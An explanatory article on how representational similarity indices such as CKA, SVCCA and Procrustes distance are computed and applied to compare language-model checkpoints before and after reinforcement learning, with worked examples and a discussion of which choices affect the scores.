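# CKA and other representational similarity indices applied to base and reinforcement-learned checkpoints

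## Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network on a very large body of writing. Most then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or a judge scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, or weights (the numbers that determine its output), to make high-scoring answers more probable. Much of models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, but its effects inside the network are harder to see.

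A representational similarity index measures how similar the internal activity of two networks is on the same text and gives the result as a single number. The best-known index, centered kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1, and it is usually close to 1 when comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. This is surprising given how differently the two models can behave. Reinforcement learning may leave the network's internal mechanisms in place and change how the model uses them, or the index may miss the part that changed. The question matters in practice because, as Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capsule Lens*, careless fine-tuning can cause broad misbehaviour, while its effects on model internals remain poorly understood.

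### One text, two matrices

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, each layer computes a new list from the output of the layer below, and a final step turns the last layer's list into probabilities for the next token. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the list that layer computes for it. It carries information about the surrounding text as well as the token itself, so "bank" has different hidden states in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

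A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved at some point in training. To compare two checkpoints, researchers run the same text through both and record the hidden states at each layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's representation at one layer as an N × D matrix, where N is the number of inputs and D is the number of neurons in the layer. Each row holds the layer's activations for one input, and each column holds one neuron's activations across all inputs. For language models, each row usually corresponds to a token. For example, *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds one matrix from the original model and one from its reasoning-trained descendant, using the same sequence of token positions for both.

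BERT base, a small older language model, has 12 layers of 768 neurons. A text of 1,000 tokens gives a table of 1,000 rows and 768 columns at each layer, so two BERT checkpoints give 12 pairs of tables. A similarity index scores each pair, and the scores form a curve from the first layer to the last, although papers often report only the average.

Each row must represent the same token in the same context in both activation matrices, or the comparison is meaningless. Both checkpoints therefore process the same fixed text. The reasoning-trained model might generate quite different text from its predecessor, and the comparison does not cover its activations on that text.

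Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational similarity from functional similarity, which concerns outputs. If two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final output step alone accounts for the difference. But two models can produce the same outputs through different representations. A high representational similarity score also doesn't guarantee similar outputs, because every index ignores some differences by design, such as a rotation of the whole space, and those differences may affect the outputs.

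### From base model to reasoning model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the example of a base model that, when asked for the capital of France, may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, as though the text were a quiz sheet. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant.

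Models now usually go through a phase called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which consists of further text prediction on a smaller selection of high-quality data. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) write in *PRISM* that the literature uses the term inconsistently, sometimes for extending the length of text a model can handle and sometimes for adding knowledge of a domain. Their mid-training uses about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science, with worked reasoning and chat conversations mixed in. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, most stayed near zero on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, but the same models improved substantially if mid-training came first.

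The developer then uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate good responses to a collection of prompts. Many recipes add preference tuning, often by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, usually several times, without an answer to copy, and a program checks whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, then scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more probable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model whose post-training ends with RLVR, explains that an automatic check removes the need for a separate reward model, whose errors could overwhelm the training signal.

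Olmo 3's developers published every stage of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training and a shorter phase on long documents. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, was then trained on about 2.3 million examples of written-out reasoning from two other models, then on about 200,000 preference pairs, and finally with RLVR on about 105,000 prompts.

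Developers do different amounts of SFT before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, whose recipe many later developers copied, had a brief "cold start" of a few thousand SFT examples before large-scale reinforcement learning, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes starting reinforcement learning only after thousands of SFT steps. "Zero-RL" skips SFT and starts from the base model. Ettinger and colleagues released a set of such models under the name RL-Zero.

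### The choice of starting checkpoint

The starting checkpoint is the saved model from which a reinforcement learning run begins. In a zero-RL run, this is the base model. Most production models go through SFT before reinforcement learning, so comparing the "base" model with the "reasoning" model measures the combined effect of several kinds of training.

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can badly mislead about which training stage caused a change. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a behavioural study of the Olmo 3 family, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had each checkpoint answer the same prompts 16 times, over 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo 3 Think kept only 38% of the base model's diversity. The intermediate checkpoints show that SFT removed 62% of the original diversity, preference tuning removed another 4%,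 and reinforcement learning restored 4%. The RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT, kept 93%. Without the intermediate checkpoints, a researcher might well have blamed reinforcement learning for the loss in Olmo 3 Think.

Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, went through the same RLVR method, but there the stage removed 5% of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the results differ because Think had little diversity left to lose when the stage began. If so, comparing a pair of checkpoints shows the effect of a given run on a given starting point rather than a general effect of reinforcement learning.

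Comparisons of hidden states, like comparisons of answer diversity, can mistake the effects of SFT for those of reinforcement learning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that SFT adds and discards many internal features, whereas reinforcement learning adds few, so comparing two checkpoints with SFT between them will tend to overstate the effect of reinforcement learning. To avoid this, Chan and colleagues restrict their main comparisons to runs with no SFT between the two checkpoints and include one SFT pair as a control.

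| Pair of checkpoints | Training between them | What a difference may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Base and Olmo 3 Think | SFT, preference tuning, RLVR | All three stages together |
| Olmo 3 Think after DPO, and the final Olmo 3 Think | RLVR | Reinforcement learning on a model that already reasons at length |
| Olmo 3 Base and Olmo 3 RL-Zero | RLVR | Reinforcement learning on a base model that has seen reasoning text |
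| DS-Distill-1.5B and NV-ProRL | RLVR | Prolonged reinforcement learning on a model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Qwen3-0.6B | SFT, in the classification of Chan and colleagues | Imitation, as a control |

In the fourth pair, the "base" model is DS-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned long reasoning from another model's answers and so is not a base model in the ordinary sense. Chan and colleagues list it in the "base" column because they use the word for whatever the reasoning model started from.

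Even a true base model may already have been trained on instruction or reasoning data. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and thinking traces in Olmo 3's mid-training to prepare it for post-training. Instella-MoE's developers use the name "Base" for a checkpoint that has already been through mid-training on reasoning-focused data, though they also release earlier checkpoints (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). If reinforcement learning then changes little inside such a model, part of the reason may be that text prediction had already produced some of the changes. Outsiders can't check this for many popular open models because the mid-training data are secret.

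### A mask, or a different model

An older argument about what post-training does underlies these comparisons. A popular image from the early 2020s shows the base model as a shoggoth, one of H. P. Lovecraft's shapeless monsters, wearing a smiley-face mask. The monster represents a system that can imitate any writer on the internet, and the mask represents the polite assistant. On this view, post-training adds the assistant, and the base model remains underneath.

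Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a milder version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a base model can simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They allow that the network beneath may be less like a monster than an operating system, with no aims of its own. Part of their evidence is that post-trained models still behave like base models outside a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the line as a fragment of a computer file and completed the file. They also cite work in which features found in a base model's hidden states carry over well to the post-trained version.

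The opposing view starts from the fact that SFT and reinforcement learning update the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) stresses this point. Training therefore produces a different system, not the original model with a removable layer added. Marks and colleagues themselves provide evidence for this view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one it tends to avoid. The model continued the message with the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, its base model produced the two outcomes about equally often. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even where the Assistant was not the one speaking.

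The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on how much is applied. The LessWrong post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* argues that a small amount could resemble selecting a character, while a large amount rewards whatever works, human-like or not, and can make the model's written reasoning hard for people to follow. Marks and colleagues also expect massively scaled post-training to make models less similar to their base, although they saw no sign during 2025 that their account was losing predictive power.

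If post-training is a mask, a layerwise comparison should show high similarity through most of the network, with any drop near the output, where hidden states are converted into a choice of words. The two checkpoints should represent ordinary documents almost identically and differ more on text in chat format. If reinforcement learning changes the model itself, similarity should fall as training goes on, including in the middle layers and on text unrelated to the training tasks.

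Neither expectation always holds. Reinforcement learning starts from a copy of the base model, so a short run will leave the two checkpoints similar whichever view is right. A new skill might also occupy only a few of the thousands of directions in the representation and barely change the score. A series of checkpoints from a long run is therefore better evidence than a single score from one pair.

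A related but narrower dispute is whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems (expansion) or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve (sharpening). The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@100 above 99%, so a low pass@1 can miss an ability the model already has. The Limit-of-RLVR study by Yue and colleagues (2025) found that standard RLVR often raises pass@1 while leaving pass@k at large k no better than the base model's, and sometimes worse. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this to problems with no correct attempts, which give the training nothing to reinforce, and argues that a graded sequence of problems can overcome this. Runwal and colleagues likewise found that a mid-trained model gradually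 learned to solve prompts that had been out of reach before reinforcement learning. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the findings by arguing that sharpening dominates where the base model is already competent, while expansion is more likely in unfamiliar domains, where there is less to forget. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as debated.

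### Sensitivity and specificity

A similarity score can't support either side until we know what the index responds to. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, describe this with two terms borrowed from statistics. An index has sensitivity if it responds to changes that affect the network's behaviour, and specificity if it does not respond to changes that leave behaviour the same.

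Two simple trials illustrate specificity and sensitivity. The first trains the same network twice from different random starting values. The two copies will usually perform much alike, so a specific index should rate them as similar. The second removes enough of the directions along which a network's activations vary that a simple classifier using those activations starts to make mistakes. A sensitive index should report a large change. An index can pass one trial and fail the other. For example, an index that always reports high similarity is perfectly specific but useless, because it can't detect the change in the second trial.

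If a similarity index lacks specificity, a low score between a model's checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning is weak evidence of a meaningful change. The score is usually near 1, which is weak evidence that nothing important changed unless the index has already proved sensitive to the kinds of changes reinforcement learning makes.

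## How CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance are computed

Each index compares two N × D representation matrices from the same layer, X from the starting checkpoint and Y from the trained one. The changes an index can detect depend on what its formula computes from X and Y.

### Centring and equivalence

The calculation almost always begins with centring, which means subtracting from each column its mean over the N tokens. Without centring, a neuron that stays near 50 on every token would make all tokens look alike in both models, which would raise the score even though the neuron carries no information about how tokens differ. From here on, X and Y are the centred matrices.

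The Frobenius norm of a matrix X, written ‖X‖, measures its overall size and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first principal component of a set of hidden states is the direction along which they vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all earlier components.

Klabunde and colleagues describe the differences that an index ignores as groups of transformations that leave its score unchanged. A rotation turns the whole cloud of hidden states without changing the distances between tokens. The exact term is orthogonal transformation, which also covers mirror images and reordering the neurons. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and squash others by any amount, as long as it flattens none of them completely, so it generally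 changes both distances and angles.

### Linear CKA

CKA measures how similar each pair of tokens is within each model, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. It does this without matching the neurons of one model with those of the other.

The Gram matrix XXᵀ holds the similarities for the first model. It is an N × N table, and its entry for two tokens is the dot product of their hidden states: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The dot product is positive if the two tokens lie on the same side of the average and negative if they lie on opposite sides. YYᵀ is the same table for the second model. To compare the tables, multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two norms:

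CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

If we read each table as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) also gives this interpretation. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if no neuron in one model correlates with any neuron in the other.

The formula has a second form. The sum ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of XXᵀYYᵀ. Moving a factor from the end of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged, so this is also the trace of YᵀXXᵀY, which is ‖YᵀX‖². The same step turns ‖XXᵀ‖ into ‖XᵀX‖. Therefore

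CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

YᵀX is a D × D table that contains, up to a constant factor, the covariance of every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. Measuring how closely the two models' token similarities match is therefore equivalent to measuring the total squared covariance between their neurons. Using YᵀX also takes less compute and memory when there are many tokens. With 50,000 tokens and 4,096 neurons, a Gram matrix has 2.5 billion entries, while YᵀX has about 17 million.

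CKA can be computed by hand for three tokens and one neuron per model. Let the neuron's centred values be (1, 0, −1) in the first model and (1, −1, 0) in the second. Only the top-left entry is nonzero in both Gram matrices, and it is 1 in each, so the numerator is 1. Each matrix has norm 2, so CKA is 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4. In the second form, YᵀX is the single number 1, and XᵀX and YᵀY are both 2, so CKA is again 1/4. The correlation between the two neurons is 1/2, and with one neuron per model CKA is the squared correlation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies linear CKA on centred data with the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in 1976 to extend the squared correlation to whole tables.

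Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced the use of CKA to compare neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The kernel in CKA is the function that scores the similarity of two tokens, and in linear CKA this function is the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a kernel that decreases with distance and so emphasises close pairs. It gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear version by default.

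Rotating X does not change the Gram matrix XXᵀ, because the rotation and its inverse cancel in the product. Scaling X uniformly does not change linear CKA, because the scale factor cancels in the division. Stretching X along a single direction changes the Gram matrix, so linear CKA can change under a general invertible map.

### Canonical correlation and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first model's neurons and a weighted sum of the second model's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the tokens. Their correlation is ρ₁. CCA then finds the next most correlated pair, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own model, and repeats this step until it has D correlations, each between 0 and 1.

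In practice a program finds them all at once. It first "whitens" each matrix:

Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and likewise Q_Y

Whitening rescales the directions in a representation until all have the same variance and none correlate. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. (Any matrix acts as a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation, and its singular values are the stretch factors.) The simplest summary is the mean:

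mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_D) / D

Some papers average the squared correlations instead. Kornblith and colleagues show that, for two layers of equal width, this average equals linear CKA computed on the whitened matrices. The essential difference between the two methods is therefore that CCA whitens the matrices, which discards the variance of each direction that CKA retains.

Because whitening discards variance, directions with almost no variance count as much as those with the most, even though they may be noise. Whitening also divides by very small numbers when the variances are very unequal, so a small change in the data can alter the result substantially.

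Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, dealt with this by removing the small directions first. Singular vector CCA has two steps:

1. Find the principal components of each matrix and keep the largest ones, enough to explain 99% of the variance.
2. Run CCA on what remains and average the correlations.

Raghu and colleagues use three invented representations to show why SVCCA first drops low-variance directions. A has 50 dimensions. B and C have 200 each, of which 50 match A perfectly. The other 150 are noise in B and useful information in C. Plain CCA gives the same correlations for A and B as for A and C, although A captures all the useful information in B and only part of it in C. Dropping low-variance directions separates the two cases, provided the noise has low variance and the useful information doesn't. Raghu and colleagues had some evidence for this from image classifiers,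 where restricting a layer of 512 neurons to the 25 leading directions found by SVCCA reduced accuracy only slightly.

The main text of *SVCCA* sets the cut-off at 99% of the variance, but the formula in its appendix adds up singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. The appendix rule keeps more of the small directions, sometimes many more. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), a study of language models, keeps enough components to explain 90% of the variance and reports both the mean correlation and the first, which is the highest by construction. Readers may therefore be unable to compare two SVCCA-style scores unless the papers state the cut-off and which correlation summary they use.

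Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept all the directions but weighted them. They had compared networks throughout training with their own final state, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled early stayed stable, while the 100 least settled kept drifting. They concluded that the drifting directions were probably noise, and that an unweighted average of the correlations would understate how similar two networks are.

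Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives each correlation a weight according to how much of the first model's activity its direction accounts for. Let hᵢ be the pattern across tokens that CCA found for the i-th pair in the first model, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the j-th column of X. Then

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, and PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

On artificial data with a known shared part and increasing noise, the plain mean fell well below the true similarity, PWCCA stayed nearly constant, and SVCCA came between them. However, PWCCA's weights come only from X, so swapping the two models can change the score. Each weight is also a sum of absolute values over neurons, so rotating X can change the score even though the distances between tokens stay the same.

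### The case against invariance to every invertible map

Raghu and colleagues considered CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps an advantage. The next layer in a network normally multiplies a layer's activations X by a weight matrix W. If an invertible matrix A changes the activations to XA and the weights change to A⁻¹W, the product is still XW, and all later computations stay the same. Two networks that differ only in this way compute the same function, so it seems reasonable to call their representations identical.

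Kornblith and colleagues accept the algebra but not the conclusion. Part of their objection is a theorem that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, an index invariant to every invertible map gives the same result for any full-rank representation. For example, with a 500-token text and a BERT layer of 768 neurons, some weighted sum of the neurons will usually reproduce any centred pattern over the tokens. CCA therefore finds perfect matches between two models whatever they have learned.

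Their other objection is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, does not treat all directions alike. In the linear case, it learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random starting values also develop similar large principal components, so the relative size of directions seems to be a repeatable property of what a network learns. An index that ignores size gives the same score to a pair of networks that match only in their large components as to a pair that match only in their small ones.

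Kornblith and colleagues backed this with a test. If two networks have the same design and differ only in their random starting values, layer 3 of one should resemble layer 3 of the other more than it resembles layer 2 or layer 5. They trained ten small image classifiers and checked, for each layer of each network, whether the most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one. With linear CKA it was 99.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for PWCCA, 9.9% for SVCCA and 1.4% for mean CCA. Guessing among the nine layers would score about 11%.

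This result did much to make CKA the standard index, but it doesn't fully carry over to language models. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to translate English into German. They used 75,804 tokens and read the representation at four places within each sublayer. This time all the indices did far better than chance, and their ranking depended on where the representation was read. After the scaling step, linear CKA matched 95.6% of sublayers and mean CCA 85.3%. After the residual addition, where researchers usually read a language model's hidden states, linear CKA matched 73.6%, SVCCA 75.9%, PWCCA 87.0% and mean CCA 90.9%.

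The test measures only specificity. It does not show whether an index would detect a modest change within one layer, which is closer to what comparing checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning requires.

### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance takes a more direct approach. Rotate one cloud of hidden states until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measure the mismatch that remains:

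d² = min over rotations R of ‖XR − Y‖²

A program does not have to search for the best rotation. Expanding the square gives

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2·tr(YᵀXR)

Only the last term depends on R, so the best rotation is the one that makes the trace largest. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is USVᵀ, that rotation is R = UVᵀ, and the trace is then the sum of the singular values. Mathematicians call this sum the nuclear norm and write it ‖XᵀY‖∗. So

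d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

The Procrustes distance grows with the size of the activations, so Ding and colleagues first divide each centred matrix by its Frobenius norm. Both norms are then 1, and the squared distance becomes 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no correlation. Some authors instead report ‖XᵀY‖∗ for the unit-norm matrices, a similarity that runs from 0 to 1 and is called the normalised Bures similarity.

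Procrustes distance and CKA both use the singular values of the same matrix of covariances between neurons. The numerator of CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², is the sum of their squares, while Procrustes distance uses their plain sum, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also sets out. Squaring makes the largest singular values dominate CKA's numerator.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) describes the unsquared Procrustes distance as a true metric, so it obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For a series of checkpoints, this means the overall change is no larger than the sum of the steps. Subtracting a similarity score from 1 does not guarantee this. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), a distance of this kind violated the inequality for 10,128 of 100,000 randomly sampled pairs of networks from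 one collection, and for 17 of 1,128 pairs from another. Taking the arccosine of the same score fixed the problem. The squared Procrustes distance used by Ding and colleagues is not a metric either, although it ranks pairs in the same order as the unsquared one.

### Neighbour overlap and mean principal angle

Neighbour overlap compares each token's k nearest neighbours in X with its k nearest neighbours in Y. Chan and colleagues find neighbours by cosine similarity, score each token by the Jaccard index, and average the scores over tokens. The Jaccard index is the number of neighbours in both sets divided by the number in either, so it is lower than the share of neighbours in common. If a token has ten neighbours in each model and five are the same, the share is 0.5, but the Jaccard index is 5/15, or about 0.33.

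Neighbour overlap depends only on how neighbours are ranked, so changing the distance between two remote clusters of tokens may have no effect, while slightly reshuffling tokens within a cluster can lower the score sharply. Cosine similarity also depends on where the origin is, so neighbour overlap may differ between raw and centred hidden states.

The mean principal angle expresses canonical correlations as an average angle in degrees. Each representation spans a subspace containing every pattern across tokens that a weighted sum of its neurons can produce. The i-th principal angle between the two subspaces is arccos ρᵢ, where ρᵢ is the i-th canonical correlation, so a perfect match gives 0° and a complete mismatch gives 90°. Researchers can use all the directions or only the k largest principal components of each model. Another version compares subspaces of directions in neuron space, spanned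 by the leading eigenvectors of XᵀX and YᵀY. This version makes sense only if each neuron in one model corresponds to the neuron with the same index in the other, and, unlike the first, it changes when one representation is rotated.

The table shows which transformations of either matrix leave each score unchanged.

| Index | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
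| Linear CKA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
| Mean CCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| SVCCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged only if the first step keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |
| Procrustes distance | Unchanged | Unchanged only after scaling to unit norm | Can change |
| Neighbour overlap (cosine) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
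| Mean principal angle (patterns across tokens, all directions) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Most of these invariances exist because neurons don't correspond by index across two networks trained from scratch, whereas they do across two checkpoints from one training run, because the second began as a copy of the first. If reinforcement learning rotated the hidden states at one layer and left the later weights unchanged, linear CKA at that layer would still be exactly 1, even though the model's outputs could change completely.

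### The spectral form of CKA

The difference between CKA and CCA is clearest when we write CKA in terms of principal components. Each component has a pattern across the tokens, namely its value on token 1, token 2 and so on. Call these patterns u₁, u₂, … for X and v₁, v₂, … for Y, each scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be the variances of the corresponding components. Leaving out a constant factor of N that later cancels, each Gram matrix is a sum with one term per component:

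XXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ, and YYᵀ = Σⱼ μⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ

Multiply the two and take the trace. The term for components i and j contributes λᵢμⱼ times the trace of uᵢuᵢᵀvⱼvⱼᵀ, which is (uᵢ·vⱼ)². Because the patterns are centred and have length 1, uᵢ·vⱼ is simply the correlation between the two components, rᵢⱼ. The patterns within one model are perpendicular, so ‖XXᵀ‖² is Σλᵢ², and similarly for Y. This gives

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼrᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

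CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their variances, so a match between two components of variance 100 counts 10,000 times as much as an equally close match between two of variance 1. Mean squared CCA is the same sum without these weights, Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ² / D.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted this kind of weighting. In their image classifiers, the part of the representation that two networks shared lay mainly in the high-variance components. In the penultimate layer, this shared part had about ten dimensions, matching the number of image classes. Most of the rest is plausibly noise in a network that sorts pictures into ten classes. But a language model has many more things to represent, and an ability that matters in only a few contexts could well lie in a low-variance component.

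### A worked example with ten directions

Suppose a layer's hidden states vary along ten uncorrelated directions, one with variance 100 and nine with variance 1. Further training leaves the large direction unchanged but replaces the nine small ones with nine new directions, also of variance 1, that correlate with nothing in the original model.

- **Linear CKA.** Only the large direction matches, so the numerator is 100 × 100 = 10,000. Each sum of squared variances is 10,000 + 9, so CKA is 10,000/10,009 = 0.9991.
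- **Mean CCA.** One correlation is 1 and nine are 0, so the mean is 0.10.
- **Squared Procrustes distance.** The total variance is 109 in each model. With both matrices at unit norm, the nuclear norm is 100/109, and the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 100/109 = 0.165.
- **SVCCA.** A 99% cut requires a variance of 107.91, so the first step keeps the large direction and eight of the small ones. One correlation in nine is 1, and the mean is 0.11.

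If the variance of the large direction is instead 1,000, that direction accounts for 1,000/1,009 of the total variance, or 99.1%. SVCCA with a 99% threshold then keeps only that direction in each model and returns 1, because it is perfectly correlated between the two. The other nine directions have all changed, but SVCCA discards them before the comparison.

| Index | Large direction has variance 100 | Large direction has variance 1,000 |
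|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9991 | 0.99999 |
| Mean CCA | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0.11 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 0.165 | 0.018 |
| Mean principal angle | 81° | 81° |

PWCCA's weights depend on the coordinates, so the PWCCA figures are for the case where each direction is a single neuron and CCA returns those neurons as its directions.

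SVCCA's result depends heavily on the cut-off. The 90% cut in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* keeps just one direction even when that direction's variance is only 100, so SVCCA would already return 1 in the first column. The appendix rule of Raghu and colleagues, which adds up singular values, keeps all ten directions in both columns and gives a score of 0.10.

Neighbour overlap would probably be low in both cases. The large direction divides the tokens into two groups that point in nearly opposite ways. Within a group, all the tokens point in almost the same direction, so each token's nearest neighbours depend largely on the small directions, which have all changed.

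Which of these numbers best describes the change depends on how later layers use the nine small directions, and none of the formulas takes that into account. If the directions were noise, CKA's result of almost no change would be accurate and mean CCA would be badly misleading. The reverse would be true if they carried what the model needs to check a step in a proof.

When training replaces only some directions with unrelated ones of the same variance, CKA falls by the replaced share of the total *squared* variance. A direction with a tenth of the largest direction's variance can therefore be replaced while lowering CKA by less than 0.01. The normalised Bures similarity falls by the replaced share of the ordinary variance, which is 9/109, or about 8%, in the first column of the table. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) derives the same contrast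 for a disturbance of a single principal component and confirms it on five sets of brain recordings. The effect grew with the square of the component's variance for CKA and in direct proportion to the variance for the Bures similarity.

Procrustes distance is thus more sensitive to small directions than CKA but less sensitive than CCA. In the second column, its squared value is only 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 2. Ding and colleagues found the same order of sensitivity when they deleted principal components from BERT, starting with the smallest. PWCCA responded first, then Procrustes distance, then CKA.

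A CKA extremely close to 1 limits how large the Procrustes distance can be. *Contravariance Theory* proves such a bound, but it loosens with the square root of the number of dimensions involved, and language models have thousands. Keeping the direction of variance 100 and replacing 1,000 small directions instead of nine gives a CKA of 10,000/11,000, or 0.91, which many readers would take as a sign of strong similarity. The squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2 × 100/1,100 = 1.82, close to its maximum of 2.

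## What moves the scores apart from training

To compare two checkpoints, researchers choose a text, decide which of its tokens become rows in the matrices they compare, and sometimes average rows together. Any of these choices can change the similarity score, even when the checkpoints stay the same.

### Text and tokens

The text given to the models can be general web writing, mathematics problems, or reasoning that one of the models wrote itself. If reinforcement learning changed only how a model handles the middle of a long derivation, a comparison on encyclopedia articles would hardly show the change. Runwal and colleagues guard against this problem by scoring three types of input separately.

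The effect of inputs on similarity scores is best documented for vision models. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets and found that the CKA between two models often changed with the dataset. It changed most for pairs with middling average scores and least for pairs with very high or very low averages. Scores near 1 should therefore be fairly stable across texts, though this is partly just because CKA can't exceed 1, which leaves these scores little room to vary.

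Word frequency also affects the scores. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) ranked English words from common to rare and compared language models on 500 words at a time. The models agreed less on rarer words, and agreement fell roughly in line with one over the square root of a word's frequency. This is expected if each model's representation of a word is a noisy estimate that depends on how many examples the model saw. The effect is probably weaker between two checkpoints of one run, because the later one inherits much of the earlier one's noise. Even so, text full of unusual symbols could score lower than newspaper text for reasons unrelated to reinforcement learning.

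Hidden states also differ between text a model reads and text it writes. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave 1,024 image captions to the language model Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine each scene. They compared its final-layer hidden states with those of a vision model given the actual images, using a corrected form of CKA explained in the next part. Hidden states averaged over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410, compared with 0.184 for those averaged over the prompt's tokens, even though the prompt already contained the caption.

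Alignment also depended on which model wrote the text. When Qwen3-14B processed text by another model, OLMo3-7B-Think, its alignment with the images rose over the early tokens and then fell. In one example, OLMo3's text placed a Dublin power station in Ontario, while Qwen3's own answer located it correctly. Comparing two checkpoints on the reasoning model's own solutions introduces the same asymmetry, because only one of them generated the text. A low score on such text may partly reflect this mismatch, and repeating the comparison on the starting checkpoint's solutions would show how much.

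The last choice is whether each row represents a token or a whole document. Researchers can reduce a document to one row by averaging the hidden states of all its tokens (mean-pooling) or by keeping only the last token's. In a prompt, early tokens carry no information about later ones, so averaging can dilute the information in the later tokens. Wang and colleagues found that the average over prompt tokens did no better than the best single tokens near the end, while the average over generated tokens did better than any individual token.

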